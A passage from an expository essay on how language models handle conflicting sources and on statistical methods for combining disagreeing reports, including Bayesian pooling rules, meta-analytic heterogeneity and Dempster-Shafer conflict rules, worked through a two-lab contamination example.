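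Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, tested whether models notice contradictions by hiding three conflicting answers in Wikipedia text of about 5,000 words. One question asked for the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country, and the text gave it as Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith in different places. No answer was correct, so a good response would point out the contradiction. Across ten models, 82.6% of responses gave only one answer, 14.2% mentioned more than one, and 3.1% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. These figures exclude the two best performers, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because the researchers stopped testing them after they consistently noticed the contradiction in the first 50 documents.

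Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, found that GPT-5.2, a later model, usually missed such disagreements too. They planted two different names for the same post, such as the chief executive of an invented company, in collections of news articles and asked who held it. GPT-5.2 gave both names in none of 2,400 trials with about 1,000 words of text, and in 13 of 2,400 with about 25,000 words.

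The prompt was partly responsible because it told the model to answer with only the full name. Without that sentence, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 37% of trials with the short texts (1,113 of 3,000). The researchers also ran it at its lowest reasoning setting, so it might do better at a higher one. Models find many more contradictions when asked to look for them. Östling and Kurfalı cite work in which top models told to search for contradictions found about 60% of the planted ones. It seems safest to make the search for conflicts a separate step rather than rely on the model to mention them while it answers something else.

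Pham Van and Tran propose a method designed for conflicting evidence, but when two documents or database entries conflicted, it reported the conflict in only 38.8% of cases with one model and 30.5% with another.

### Which sources models favour

When a model silently picks one answer, repetition has the most consistent effect on its choice. In the Xaltruvia test, stating an answer five times instead of once multiplied the odds that Llama-3.1-8B would choose it by about 63. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, it multiplied them by only 2.3, but larger models weren't reliably less susceptible. The factor was 8.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 5.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. The sound or spelling of a name also mattered. Other things being equal, the odds of Llama-3.1-8B choosing Zequarith were about one-twelfth of its odds of choosing Dralveth.

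Repetition can even sway a model more than independent support does. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and recorded how four models answered without any documents. The models then received up to ten documents that opposed their answer, either separate documents or paraphrases of a single one. All four models changed their answers more often after the paraphrases, by 6 to 12 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was 69.8% with paraphrases and 62.9% with separate documents. Separate documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, but paraphrases changed more as the number grew. Ten copies of a press release could therefore mislead a language model even if it isn't programmed to count pages.

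A source's prestige also affects which answer a model favours. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, places and companies. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the researchers measured how attributing them to different sources changed the probability of each answer. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. These preferences are reasonable when nothing else is known, but a famous newspaper may just be reprinting Lab B's release.

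Repetition overturned this ranking. When a table from one social media user appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over a government table that appeared once, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. The second copy added no independent evidence, because it came from the same user. When the identical tables came from two different users, the shift was 34 points. But when Schuster and colleagues printed the table once under both users' names, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government source.

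The evidence on position is less consistent. The abstract of the Xaltruvia study reports a bias towards answers that come late in the text, but its detailed results show no such general effect. Some models favoured later answers and others avoided them, depending on the layout. Yang and colleagues found a bias towards earlier evidence. When documents described different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the influence on Llama-3.1-8B's summaries. Naphade also found that early documents carried more weight, though for Llama-3.1-70B the difference was only 3.5%.

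A source that appears late in the prompt was not necessarily published recently. In the tests by Khatri and colleagues, publication dates had no measurable effect on how decision models labelled conflicts, although dates are the obvious way to recognise an outdated page. A system that needs the newest lab result should compare the dates in ordinary code rather than rely on the model to use them.

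A source's language can also affect which source a model follows. Östling and Kurfalı swapped the languages of the two planted names and checked whether the model's answer changed. Language decided the answer in at most about a tenth of cases, but in those cases the models tended to pass over information in Russian, and many favoured the language of the question. If Lab A reports in English and Lab B in Russian, a model may be more likely to give an English-speaking manager Lab A's result simply because it is in English.

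Telling models to ignore repetition helps only a little. When Schuster and colleagues added a warning that repetition alone should not influence the choice, in most cases it failed to restore the original ranking of sources. Further training combined with a prompt about credibility worked better, reducing the effect of repetition on a small model, Gemma-3-4B, by up to 79.2%. The tests used short tables and multiple-choice questions, so the method may not work as well on ordinary web pages.

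A simpler approach is to change what the model reads. The system can state each claim once and list every source that makes it. Naphade also recommends removing duplicates, shuffling the order of documents and deliberately searching for ones that disagree. When the models in that study started with one document on each side, they changed their answers less often. Repetition also had less influence on Llama-3.1-70B, though some smaller models still gave paraphrases more weight.

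Asking the model which source most influenced its answer is unreliable. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one in only 26% of cases. For the lab reports, a system can run the same removal test by answering the question again without Lab A's page, and then without Lab B's.

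## Combining sources by Bayesian fusion

Once a system has set aside duplicates and confirmed that both labs tested the same food, it still has to decide how to combine their reports of 0.9 and 0.1. Bayesian fusion includes several formulas, which can give quite different answers for the same reports.

### Three pooling rules

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the sources' probabilities:

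p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

The weights add up to 1, and a more trusted source gets a larger weight. With equal weights, reports of 0.9 and 0.3 give a combined value of 0.60.

The *logarithmic pool*, also called the geometric pool, works with odds, p / (1 − p), which are 9 for a report of 0.9 and about 0.43 for 0.3. With two equally weighted sources, the pooled odds are

o = √(o₁ × o₂)

which is about 1.96 here, or a probability of 0.66. The name comes from an equivalent method, which is to average the logarithms of the odds.

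The third rule multiplies *likelihood ratios*. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the batch is contaminated than if it is clean. If the labs' evidence is independent, Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂

From an even prior, the prior odds are 1, so a lab that reports 0.9 must have found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying 9 by 0.43 gives odds of 3.86, or a probability of 0.79. (Dempster's rule, from evidence theory, gives the same result when the sources leave no belief uncommitted.)

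| Reports | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The choice of rule makes no difference in the split case, but it matters in the last row, even though the labs agree there. The manager's threshold is about 0.29, so they would hold this batch under either averaging rule but ship it if the system multiplied.

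### Which rule fits which situation

The right formula depends on what the numbers represent and how the sources are related. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows this by simulating situations in which each rule is exactly correct. The linear pool is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. The manager is in this position before the audit, when either Lab A's probability or Lab B's is the right one.

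The logarithmic pool suits sources that have the same evidence but interpret it differently. If two analysts read the same instrument printout and both give a probability of 0.9, the second opinion adds no evidence, and the combined probability should stay at 0.9.

Multiplication suits sources with separate evidence. If two labs took their own samples and used different equipment, two reports of 0.9 should reinforce each other. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, make this argument about a panel of climate experts who each start from a much lower prior and reach 0.9 from private information. The panel knows more than any member, so its probability should be above 0.9.

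Dietrich and List also argue that the linear pool can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way of respecting the evidence. That seems too strong, because the average is the right probability in the situation Tammet and colleagues describe. Many real sources are partly dependent and fall between these cases.

Multiplication also requires care with the prior. If both labs started from the same prior, each report already includes it, so the system has to divide it out once:

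pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ ÷ prior odds

Suppose 10% of batches are contaminated and both labs took this into account. The prior odds are then 1/9, and reports of 0.9 and 0.1 give combined odds of 9 × 1/9 ÷ 1/9 = 9, or a probability of 0.9. Lab B's 0.1 equals the base rate, so its test gave no evidence either way. Without dividing by the prior odds, the system would count the prior twice and answer 0.5. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) also warns about this double counting. A system therefore needs to know each lab's prior before it treats 0.9 and 0.1 as opposing evidence.

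### Properties that no rule can combine

Statisticians often compare pooling rules by the properties a good rule should have. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the early work, and *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) surveys the field up to the present. Three properties cause most of the difficulties.

*Unanimity preservation* means that if all the sources give the same probabilities, the pool gives them too. The linear and logarithmic pools have this property, but multiplication doesn't, since it turns two reports of 0.9 into 0.99.

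*Eventwise independence* means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the sources' probabilities for that event. The linear pool has this property, but the logarithmic pool lacks it when there are more than two possibilities. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people both put the chance of no rain at 0.5 but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Logarithmic pooling over all three outcomes raises the pooled chance of no rain slightly above 0.5.

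*External Bayesianity* means that when everyone learns the same new fact, the result is the same whether the sources update before pooling or the system updates the pool afterwards. Suppose both labs see a positive result from a quick test, which is four times as likely for a contaminated batch as for a clean one. Lab A moves from 0.9 to 0.97 and Lab B from 0.1 to 0.31, so their new average is 0.64. But if the system averages first, it gets 0.5, which updates to 0.80. The logarithmic pool gives 0.80 in either order.

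With three or more possibilities, as when the labs distinguish salmonella from listeria, only linear pools have both of the first two properties, and a linear pool has the third only if it gives one source all the weight. So a rule that returns a single probability can have all three only by ignoring every source but one. This conflict doesn't arise for a yes-or-no question, where the logarithmic pool has all three.

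The gap between 0.64 and 0.80 arises because the labs kept equal weights after the quick test, so it is less damaging to the linear pool than it looks. Suppose the test is positive for 80% of contaminated batches and 20% of clean ones. Lab A would then have assigned a probability of 0.74 to a positive result, and Lab B 0.26. The positive result is therefore evidence that Lab A was right, and if the system uses 0.74 and 0.26 as the new weights, the average is 0.80. Elkin and Pettigrew use a 1968 theorem by Howard Raiffa to make the same point. A system can adjust the weights this way only if it has kept the labs' reports separate.

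Eventwise independence has its own drawback, which Kyburg and Pittarelli illustrate in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*. In their example, someone asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether he is an extraterrestrial. A strange answer to the second question is a good reason to discount the same professor's answer to the first, but a rule that considers one event at a time can't take that into account. Similarly, if Lab B recorded an impossible storage temperature, the manager should trust its contamination result less.

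Some statisticians think these inconsistencies matter little. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Dennis Lindley and later Genest and Zidek replied that a pooled opinion is not one person's belief and doesn't have to behave like one. That is a fair defense of a pool used to summarize opinion, but it is less reassuring for a manager who has to act on the number.

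### Treating opinions as data

A more thorough approach treats each report as an observation about the source. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, trace it to work from 1968 and 1974, and quote P. A. Morris's summary: "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information." The calculation is

P(contaminated | reports) ∝ P(contaminated) × P(reports | contaminated)

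with the same calculation for "clean", after which the system rescales the two results to add up to 1.

Suppose Lab A has reported a 0.9 probability of contamination for 60% of contaminated batches and 20% of clean ones. A report of 0.9 from Lab A then has a likelihood ratio of 3, rather than the 9 implied by taking it at face value from an even prior, because the lab tends to overstate its evidence. Lab B has reported 0.1 for 10% of contaminated batches and 40% of clean ones, a ratio of 1/4. If the prior is even and the labs' errors are independent, the two reports together give odds of contamination of 3/4, or a probability of 0.43.

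Without that assumption, the system needs the probability of every combination of reports, both for contaminated batches and for clean ones. If each source chooses from ten levels, two sources have 100 possible combinations and ten sources have 10 billion. Dietrich and List think it is unclear where such a detailed model could come from or how a group could agree on it. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) adds that the calculation is intractable in the fully general case.

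A practical shortcut is to learn a few weights from past cases. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) collected probabilities from 15 language models on 254 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. Weights learned from 160 older questions gave more accurate forecasts on 94 newer ones than any single model, the mean, the median or the logarithmic pool. A neural network did about as well as a simple weighted combination. The simplest useful formula Douven found for imitating the network depended only on how the models disagreed. A system that keeps only the average forecast loses that information.

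The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) answers each question five times and can average the results, which sometimes differ a lot because each run makes different searches. Averaging is useful because the squared error of the average forecast is never worse than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. If the batch turns out to be contaminated, Lab A's squared error is 0.01 and Lab B's is 0.81, which averages 0.41, while their average forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. But averaging hides why the runs differed. The system also enters 0.5 for a run that fails, which treats missing evidence as balanced evidence.

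### Pushing forecasts away from the middle

Forecasters often *extremize* an average, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1. Baron and colleagues (2014) explain why this helps in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Near either end of the scale, random errors can move a probability further towards 0.5 than away from it. Forecasters also keep their estimates closer to 0.5 because they know they have only part of the evidence, but the group has more of it than any member.

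A common method multiplies the sources' average log-odds by a factor γ. For two sources, γ = 1 gives the logarithmic pool, and γ = 2 gives the same result as multiplying their odds from an even prior. With γ = 1.5, reports of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.73. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that γ is one more number for the forecaster to choose, and a value that worked on past questions may not suit new ones.

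Extremizing can also push in the wrong direction. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that it should be measured from the base rate. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%. In the published version of their paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the Bayesian method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset. This happened much more often when the sources fell on both sides of the base rate, which is a reason not to extremize by default when sources disagree in that way.

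### Two measurements far apart

Pooling can hide even more when the sources report measurements. Suppose the labs measure the level of a toxin in the batch. Lab A reports 10 and Lab B reports 20, each with a standard error of 1. *Precision weighting* gives each measurement a weight of one over its squared standard error. The weights are equal here, so the combined estimate is 15, with a standard error of

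1 / √(1 + 1) ≈ 0.71

The combined estimate is more certain than either lab's, yet its 95% interval, from 13.6 to 16.4, contains neither lab's result. If both labs had reported 15, the system would have produced the same estimate and standard error, because the formula for the standard error doesn't include the measurements.

The method assumes that both labs measured the same quantity and that their results differ only by random error. If that were true, a gap of 10 or more would occur less than once in 100 billion pairs of tests, so the system should reject the assumption.

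A *random-effects model* drops it. Researchers use such models in *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of several studies. The model allows each source its own true value, and these values vary around an overall mean with a standard deviation τ. The usual calculation starts with Q, the sum of squared distances from the weighted mean, with each distance measured in standard errors:

Q = (10 − 15)² / 1² + (20 − 15)² / 1² = 50

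Random error alone would give an average Q of 1, which is the number of sources minus one. In this case the excess of 49 is the estimate of τ², so τ is 7. The combined estimate is still 15, but its standard error is now √((49 + 1) / 2) = 5.

A third option is a *mixture*, which puts half the probability near 10 and half near 20. This is the linear pool applied to whole distributions, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes it as the usual way to combine them. The mixture has two peaks, at 10 and 20, each more than 100,000 times as likely as 15.

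The other two pooling rules also have counterparts here. Multiplying the labs' distributions gives the same result as precision weighting, and the logarithmic pool gives 15 with a standard error of 1. Now suppose a batch is unsafe above a level of 18:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that the level is above 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision weighting | 15 | 0.71 | 0.00001 |
| Logarithmic pool | 15 | 1 | 0.001 |
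| Random effects | 15 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Even mixture | 15 | 5.1 | 0.49 |

With the manager's usual costs, the first three results favour shipping and the last favours holding. The random-effects and mixture results have almost the same mean and standard deviation, so a report giving only those two figures would not show the manager the difference. Random effects suit labs with many small biases that tend to cancel out, while a mixture suits a case in which one lab made a mistake.

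### Measuring variation between studies

Meta-analysts usually report variation between studies as I², the share of the observed variation that comes from real differences and not from random error:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

where k is the number of sources (a negative result counts as zero). For the two labs it is 49/50, or 98%. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* warns that researchers often mistake this figure for the size of the differences. Two labs that reported 10.0 and 10.1, each with a standard error of 0.01, would also have an I² of 98%, although the manager would hardly care about the gap. *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I² in Meta-Analysis* recommends also reporting τ, which is in the same units as the measurements. It is 7 for the first pair of labs and 0.07 for the second.

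A *prediction interval* estimates where the true value for a new, similar source would fall. The protocol *Testing frequency and student achievement* gives the formula

mean ± t × √(τ² + V)

where V is the squared standard error of the mean and t is a multiplier that grows when there are few sources. Suppose ten labs measured the toxin, five reporting 10 and five reporting 20, again with standard errors of 1. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 11.7 to 18.3 and misses every lab's result. The prediction interval runs from about 2.5 to 27.5 and covers them all. It warns the manager that labs vary widely, though not that they fall into two groups.

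The manager's two labs are too few for a prediction interval, which requires at least three studies, according to *A 7-Step Guideline for Qualitative Synthesis and Meta-Analysis of Observational Studies*. Even three give very little information. If a third lab reported 15, the usual formula would give an interval from about −57 to 87, even though a toxin level can't be negative. With so few sources, showing the results themselves is more useful.

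### Does fusion have to hide disagreement?

Defenders of Bayesian fusion can reply that these losses come from poor models and short summaries. A fuller model would include the chance that a lab is faulty, and its *posterior*, the updated probability of every possibility, would still reflect the disagreement.

The two measurements show how this works. Suppose each lab has a 90% chance of being sound. A sound lab measures the true level with a standard error of 1, and a faulty one is equally likely to report any number from 0 to 100. Before the tests, every true level from 0 to 100 is equally likely. After reports of 10 and 20, Bayes' rule gives:

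- a 47% chance that only Lab A is sound, so the level is near 10
- a 47% chance that only Lab B is sound, so the level is near 20
- a 5% chance that both are faulty
- about two chances in a billion that both are sound.

This would be an excellent report for the manager. It shows that at least one lab has almost certainly made a mistake, and that it's impossible to tell from the reports which one. The disagreement is hidden only if the system reports just the posterior mean, 16.8. Under the model, the probability that the true level is within 1 of that figure is less than 1%.

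The reply is correct about the mathematics, but the answer depends heavily on assumptions that two measurements can't test. If Lab A's prior chance of being sound were 99% instead of 90%, the chance that only Lab A is sound would rise from 47% to 91%. The reports don't help in choosing between these priors, because the model treats a faulty lab as equally likely to report 10 or 20. If the system's designers instead assumed that every lab has a moderate bias, they would return to a random-effects model with a single peak at 15.

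The system can justify a reliability figure for a lab with hundreds of checked results, but its figure for a web page it has never fetched before may be little more than a guess. A detailed posterior based on such a guess can look more objective than it is. The system should at least repeat the calculation with other plausible assumptions and see whether the manager's decision changes.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

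Another response is to use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people who disagree should begin a joint inquiry from common ground, without ruling out any view still in dispute. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, develop this into a pooling rule in which the group's opinion is the set of every source's probability and all their weighted averages. For the two labs, the set contains every value from 0.1 to 0.9.

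Such sets have all three properties, which no reasonable single-number rule can. For example, the range after the positive quick test is 0.31 to 0.97 whether the labs update before or after pooling.

However, the full range makes disagreement look like imprecision. Two labs that agree only that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.9 produce the same range as one lab that reports 0.1 and another that reports 0.9. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a simpler version that avoids this by keeping only the sources' own probabilities, here 0.1 and 0.9. If all the sources judge two events to be independent, this version also preserves that judgement, which the full range may not. Levi would include the averages because each is a possible compromise, but a manager who wants to know what the labs found has little use for values that neither lab reported.

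Both versions include every source, however unreliable. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that one extreme opinion can stretch the range to roughly 0.01 to 0.99. Robert Nau similarly objected that pooling more opinions this way can never make the result more precise. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that larger groups naturally share less common ground, and that new evidence, not averaging, should reduce uncertainty. Their reply is reasonable for a group starting an investigation but less helpful to a system that has fetched fifty web pages, some of them nonsense, so checking the sources beforehand becomes more important.

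New evidence can also widen the set, an effect called *dilation*. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of contamination is exactly 0.5. The manager then reads a sensor that is correct with some unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the same for clean and contaminated batches. If the sensor indicates contamination, the probability of contamination equals the sensor's accuracy, so it could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If the sensor indicates a clean batch, the probability is one minus the accuracy, which gives the same range. Either reading therefore widens the manager's probability from exactly 0.5 to that whole range.

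This can lead to odd decisions. Holding the batch has an expected cost of 20 before the reading. Afterwards, an ambiguity-averse manager, who judges each option by its worst case, would put the cost of holding at 36 and the cost of shipping at 90. The manager would therefore pay up to 16 to avoid seeing a free reading. A Bayesian who considered high and low accuracy equally plausible would keep the probability at 0.5 and have no reason to avoid the sensor.

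Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept that dilation can happen in the short run, but say that enough evidence generally narrows the set. One can also defend the wide range as an honest description of a sensor that might be right most of the time or wrong most of the time. But the manager still has to choose, and a set of probabilities doesn't settle the choice without a further rule. Genest and Zidek raised this problem when they wrote that it was unclear how anyone could use such a set "at the end of the day".

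## Combining sources by evidence theory

Evidence theory also gives the manager a range instead of a single probability. It lets a source state how much of its evidence is undecided, and it produces a separate figure for how far the sources contradict each other. Most of the theory's rules for combining sources discard that figure or turn it into something else.

### Masses, belief and plausibility

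Each source divides one unit of support among sets of possible answers. The amount it puts on a set is that set's *mass*, written m. For the batch, the sets that can receive mass are "contaminated", "clean" and "either", which contains both answers. Mass on "either" is support that the source can't divide between the two. The masses add up to 1, and in the standard theory the empty set gets none.

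*Uncertainty-aware quantum machine learning based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin. If the coin is known to be fair, heads and tails each get a mass of 0.5. If nothing is known about it, the set of both outcomes gets a mass of 1. Similarly, the labs in the even-chance case each put 0.5 on "contaminated" and 0.5 on "clean", while in the untested case all the mass is on "either".

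The masses give each answer a lower and an upper figure. *Belief* counts the support that points to the answer, and *plausibility* counts all the support that doesn't rule it out:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over every non-empty set B that lies inside A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A

Suppose Lab A found contamination but thinks there is a 20% chance that its test failed and so shows nothing. It puts 0.8 on "contaminated" and 0.2 on "either". Its belief in contamination is then 0.8, and the plausibility of contamination is 1. Splitting the undecided 0.2 equally between the two answers gives contamination a probability of 0.9, which is what Lab A reported at the start. Philippe Smets called this kind of figure the *pignistic probability* and used it to make decisions. Lab B puts 0.8 on "clean" and 0.2 on "either", which gives contamination a probability of 0.1.

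Lab A could also have assigned a mass of 0.9 to "contaminated" and 0.1 to "clean". The pignistic probability of contamination would still be 0.9, but the lab would have some evidence for a clean batch and no undecided evidence. A system that receives only the 0.9 has to guess which assignment the lab made.

### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines two sources by pairing every set from one with every set from the other. For each pair, it multiplies the two masses and assigns the product to the intersection of the sets.

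| | Lab B: clean (0.8) | Lab B: either (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A: contaminated (0.8)** | nothing in common: 0.64 | contaminated: 0.16 |
| **Lab A: either (0.2)** | clean: 0.16 | either: 0.04 |

The 0.64 is the *conflict mass*, K, which is the share of the combined support that falls on incompatible claims:

K = sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C with nothing in common

Dempster's rule discards K and scales up the rest so that it adds up to 1:

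m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

"Contaminated" and "clean" each get 0.16 / 0.36, or 0.44, and "either" gets 0.11. The range for contamination therefore runs from 0.44 to 0.56. A manager who saw only this range would probably conclude that the labs agree the chance of contamination is roughly even.

The range is also narrower than either lab's own range, which is 0.2 wide. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026) prove in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* that, for a yes-or-no question, every informative report shrinks the undecided mass, even one that contradicts all the earlier reports. With five labs on each side, the range would be 0.4999 to 0.5001. A narrow range under Dempster's rule therefore doesn't show that the sources agree.

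The rule assumes the sources are independent, so it counts copies as new evidence, just as multiplying likelihoods does. Combining two copies of Lab A's report raises the belief in contamination from 0.8 to 0.96. Martin (2019), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, says that dependent sources need a rule that leaves identical reports unchanged. Averaging the masses is the simplest such rule.

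### Other ways to treat the conflict

Ronald Yager's rule treats conflict as a sign that the sources are ignorant, so it adds K to "either". For the two labs, "either" rises from 0.04 to 0.68, and the range for contamination becomes 0.16 to 0.84.

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed a more selective rule, which moves each conflicting product to the set containing both of the clashing claims. With only two possible answers, that set includes every answer, so the result is the same as Yager's, but with more answers the rules can differ. Suppose Lab A puts 0.8 on salmonella, Lab B puts 0.8 on listeria, and each leaves 0.2 undecided among salmonella, listeria and clean. The conflicting product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dubois and Prade's rule moves it to "salmonella or listeria", so belief in contamination is 0.96. Yager's rule moves it to the full set, which includes "clean", so belief in contamination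 is only 0.32, even though the labs agree that contamination is likely.

*Proportional conflict redistribution*, or PCR5, returns each conflicting product to the two claims that produced it, in proportion to their masses. If one source's mass on X clashes with the other's mass on Y, X gets back

m₁(X)² × m₂(Y) / (m₁(X) + m₂(Y))

The labs' masses are equal, so "contaminated" and "clean" each get back 0.32. The range is then 0.48 to 0.52.

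Smets's *transferable belief model* leaves K where it fell, on the empty set, and reports it as a separate figure.

| Rule | Contaminated | Clean | Either | Conflict | Range for contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | discarded | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| Yager, or Dubois and Prade | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 | moved to "either" | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| PCR5 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | returned to the claims | 0.48 to 0.52 |
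| Smets | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 to 0.20 |

PCR5 hides the disagreement even more than Dempster's rule does. Yager's wide range at least shows the manager that the question is unsettled, but it doesn't distinguish disagreement from ignorance. One weak test that put 0.16 on each answer and left 0.68 undecided would give the same result. The manager might therefore order a third test instead of auditing the first two.

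Yager's rule also misrepresents the even-chance case. Both labs put 0.5 on each answer, so half of the combined support falls on incompatible claims, and the range becomes 0.25 to 0.75 although the labs agree completely. Dempster's rule and PCR5 give exactly 0.5.

Of these, only Smets's model shows the manager a figure for the conflict, 0.64, but the manager needs to see it beside the range. The whole range, from 0.16 to 0.20, is below the threshold of about 0.29 for holding the batch, so a manager who overlooked the conflict figure might ship the batch.

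All these rules give a pignistic probability of 0.5 in the split case. Smets's formula for that probability divides by 1 − K, so the conflict still disappears at the decision step, as Martin points out. A system that uses evidence theory internally but displays only one number leaves the manager no better informed than simple averaging would.

Conflict between sources can also mean that the true answer isn't on the list, a possibility Smets allowed for. When doctors disagree about a diagnosis, for example, the patient may have a disease that neither considered, or two diseases at once. But a batch must be either contaminated or clean, so if both labs tested the same food, the conflict of 0.64 suggests that at least one of them has misleading evidence.

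The order can also matter when a system reads documents one at a time. Suppose a third lab gives the same report as Lab A. If the system uses Yager's rule to combine Labs A and B and then adds the third lab, its belief in contamination is 0.70. If it combines the two agreeing labs first and adds Lab B last, its belief is 0.19. Martin's version for many sources multiplies all the reports before moving any conflict, which gives 0.19 in every order. The results of Dempster's rule and Smets's model don't depend on order either.

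### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is an example that the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published in 1979. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) works through the numbers. One doctor puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a brain tumour. Another puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. The only diagnosis they have in common is the tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. K is therefore 0.9999, and the combined mass on a tumour is

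0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999) = 1

The rule concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

The other rules avoid this conclusion. Yager's rule leaves 0.9999 of the belief mass undecided among the three diagnoses. PCR5 gives meningitis and concussion almost 0.5 each and a tumour about 0.0003. Dubois and Prade's rule puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion", which is probably the most useful summary for another doctor.

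The computer scientist Rolf Haenni defended Dempster's rule in two ways. One was to argue, in a mailing-list post titled *Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (Haenni, 1999), that Bayesian inference is a special case of evidence theory, so any criticism of Dempster's rule is also a criticism of Bayesian inference. Multiplying the doctors' probabilities gives the same answer as Dempster's rule. Meningitis gets 0.99 × 0 = 0, concussion gets 0 × 0.99 = 0 and a tumour gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which becomes 1 after rescaling.

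This shows that Dempster's rule is no worse than multiplication here, but not that either is appropriate. A Bayesian could also model how often each doctor is wrong, or average their probabilities to get 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01.

Haenni's 2005 reply is stronger. According to *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*, a guide to a statistics package, he argued that the strange result comes mainly from how Zadeh set up the case. The first doctor puts no mass on concussion, and the second puts none on meningitis. If both doctors are completely reliable about what they exclude, a tumour is the only diagnosis left, however unlikely it seemed.

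A little doubt changes the result greatly. If each doctor moves 1% of their mass to "any of the three", Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.49 each and a tumour about 0.015. The guide then allows for more doubt by assuming only that at least one doctor is right. A tumour then has a plausibility of about 0.02, compared with 0.99 for each of the other diseases.

*DSmT*, a paper by the developers of PCR5, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original open. That is true, but the original describes two infallible doctors who almost completely contradict each other, so nobody should expect a sensible compromise between them. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) similarly notes that the rule assumes experts are fully reliable and gives counterintuitive results when they aren't.

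Haenni is right about the mathematics, but Zadeh's example is a serious warning for anyone building a system. Real sources often report zero when they mean "very unlikely" or "I didn't consider it", and software will use the zero as given. The output is then a confident diagnosis that doesn't show the 0.9999 conflict between the sources.

More evidence can't repair the damage. He, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *FNBT*, prove that when one source completely excludes a claim that another supports, Dempster's rule can make a possible answer impossible, and no later report can restore it. In Zadeh's example, a hundred more doctors who were each 99% sure of meningitis and gave a tumour 1% would leave the tumour certain. (The same is true of a Bayesian probability of zero.)

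He and colleagues are mainly concerned with sources that choose from different lists of possible answers. They give the example of two programs that identify iris flowers. One learned only the species setosa and versicolor, and the other only versicolor and virginica. The second program's lack of support for setosa isn't evidence against setosa, because that species isn't one of the answers the program can give.

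One solution is to reinterpret a vote for one known answer as a vote against the source's other known answers. The first doctor's 0.99 on meningitis becomes 0.99 on "not a tumour", which leaves concussion possible. After the same change to the second doctor's report, Dempster's rule assigns 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" and 0.0001 to a tumour.

This makes sense for the flower programs. But it also reduces K from 0.9999 to 0, so the doctors no longer seem to disagree. If the first doctor had examined the patient for concussion and ruled it out, the method would hide a real dispute. A system needs to distinguish between answers a source rejected and answers it never considered.

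### Why K is a poor measure of disagreement

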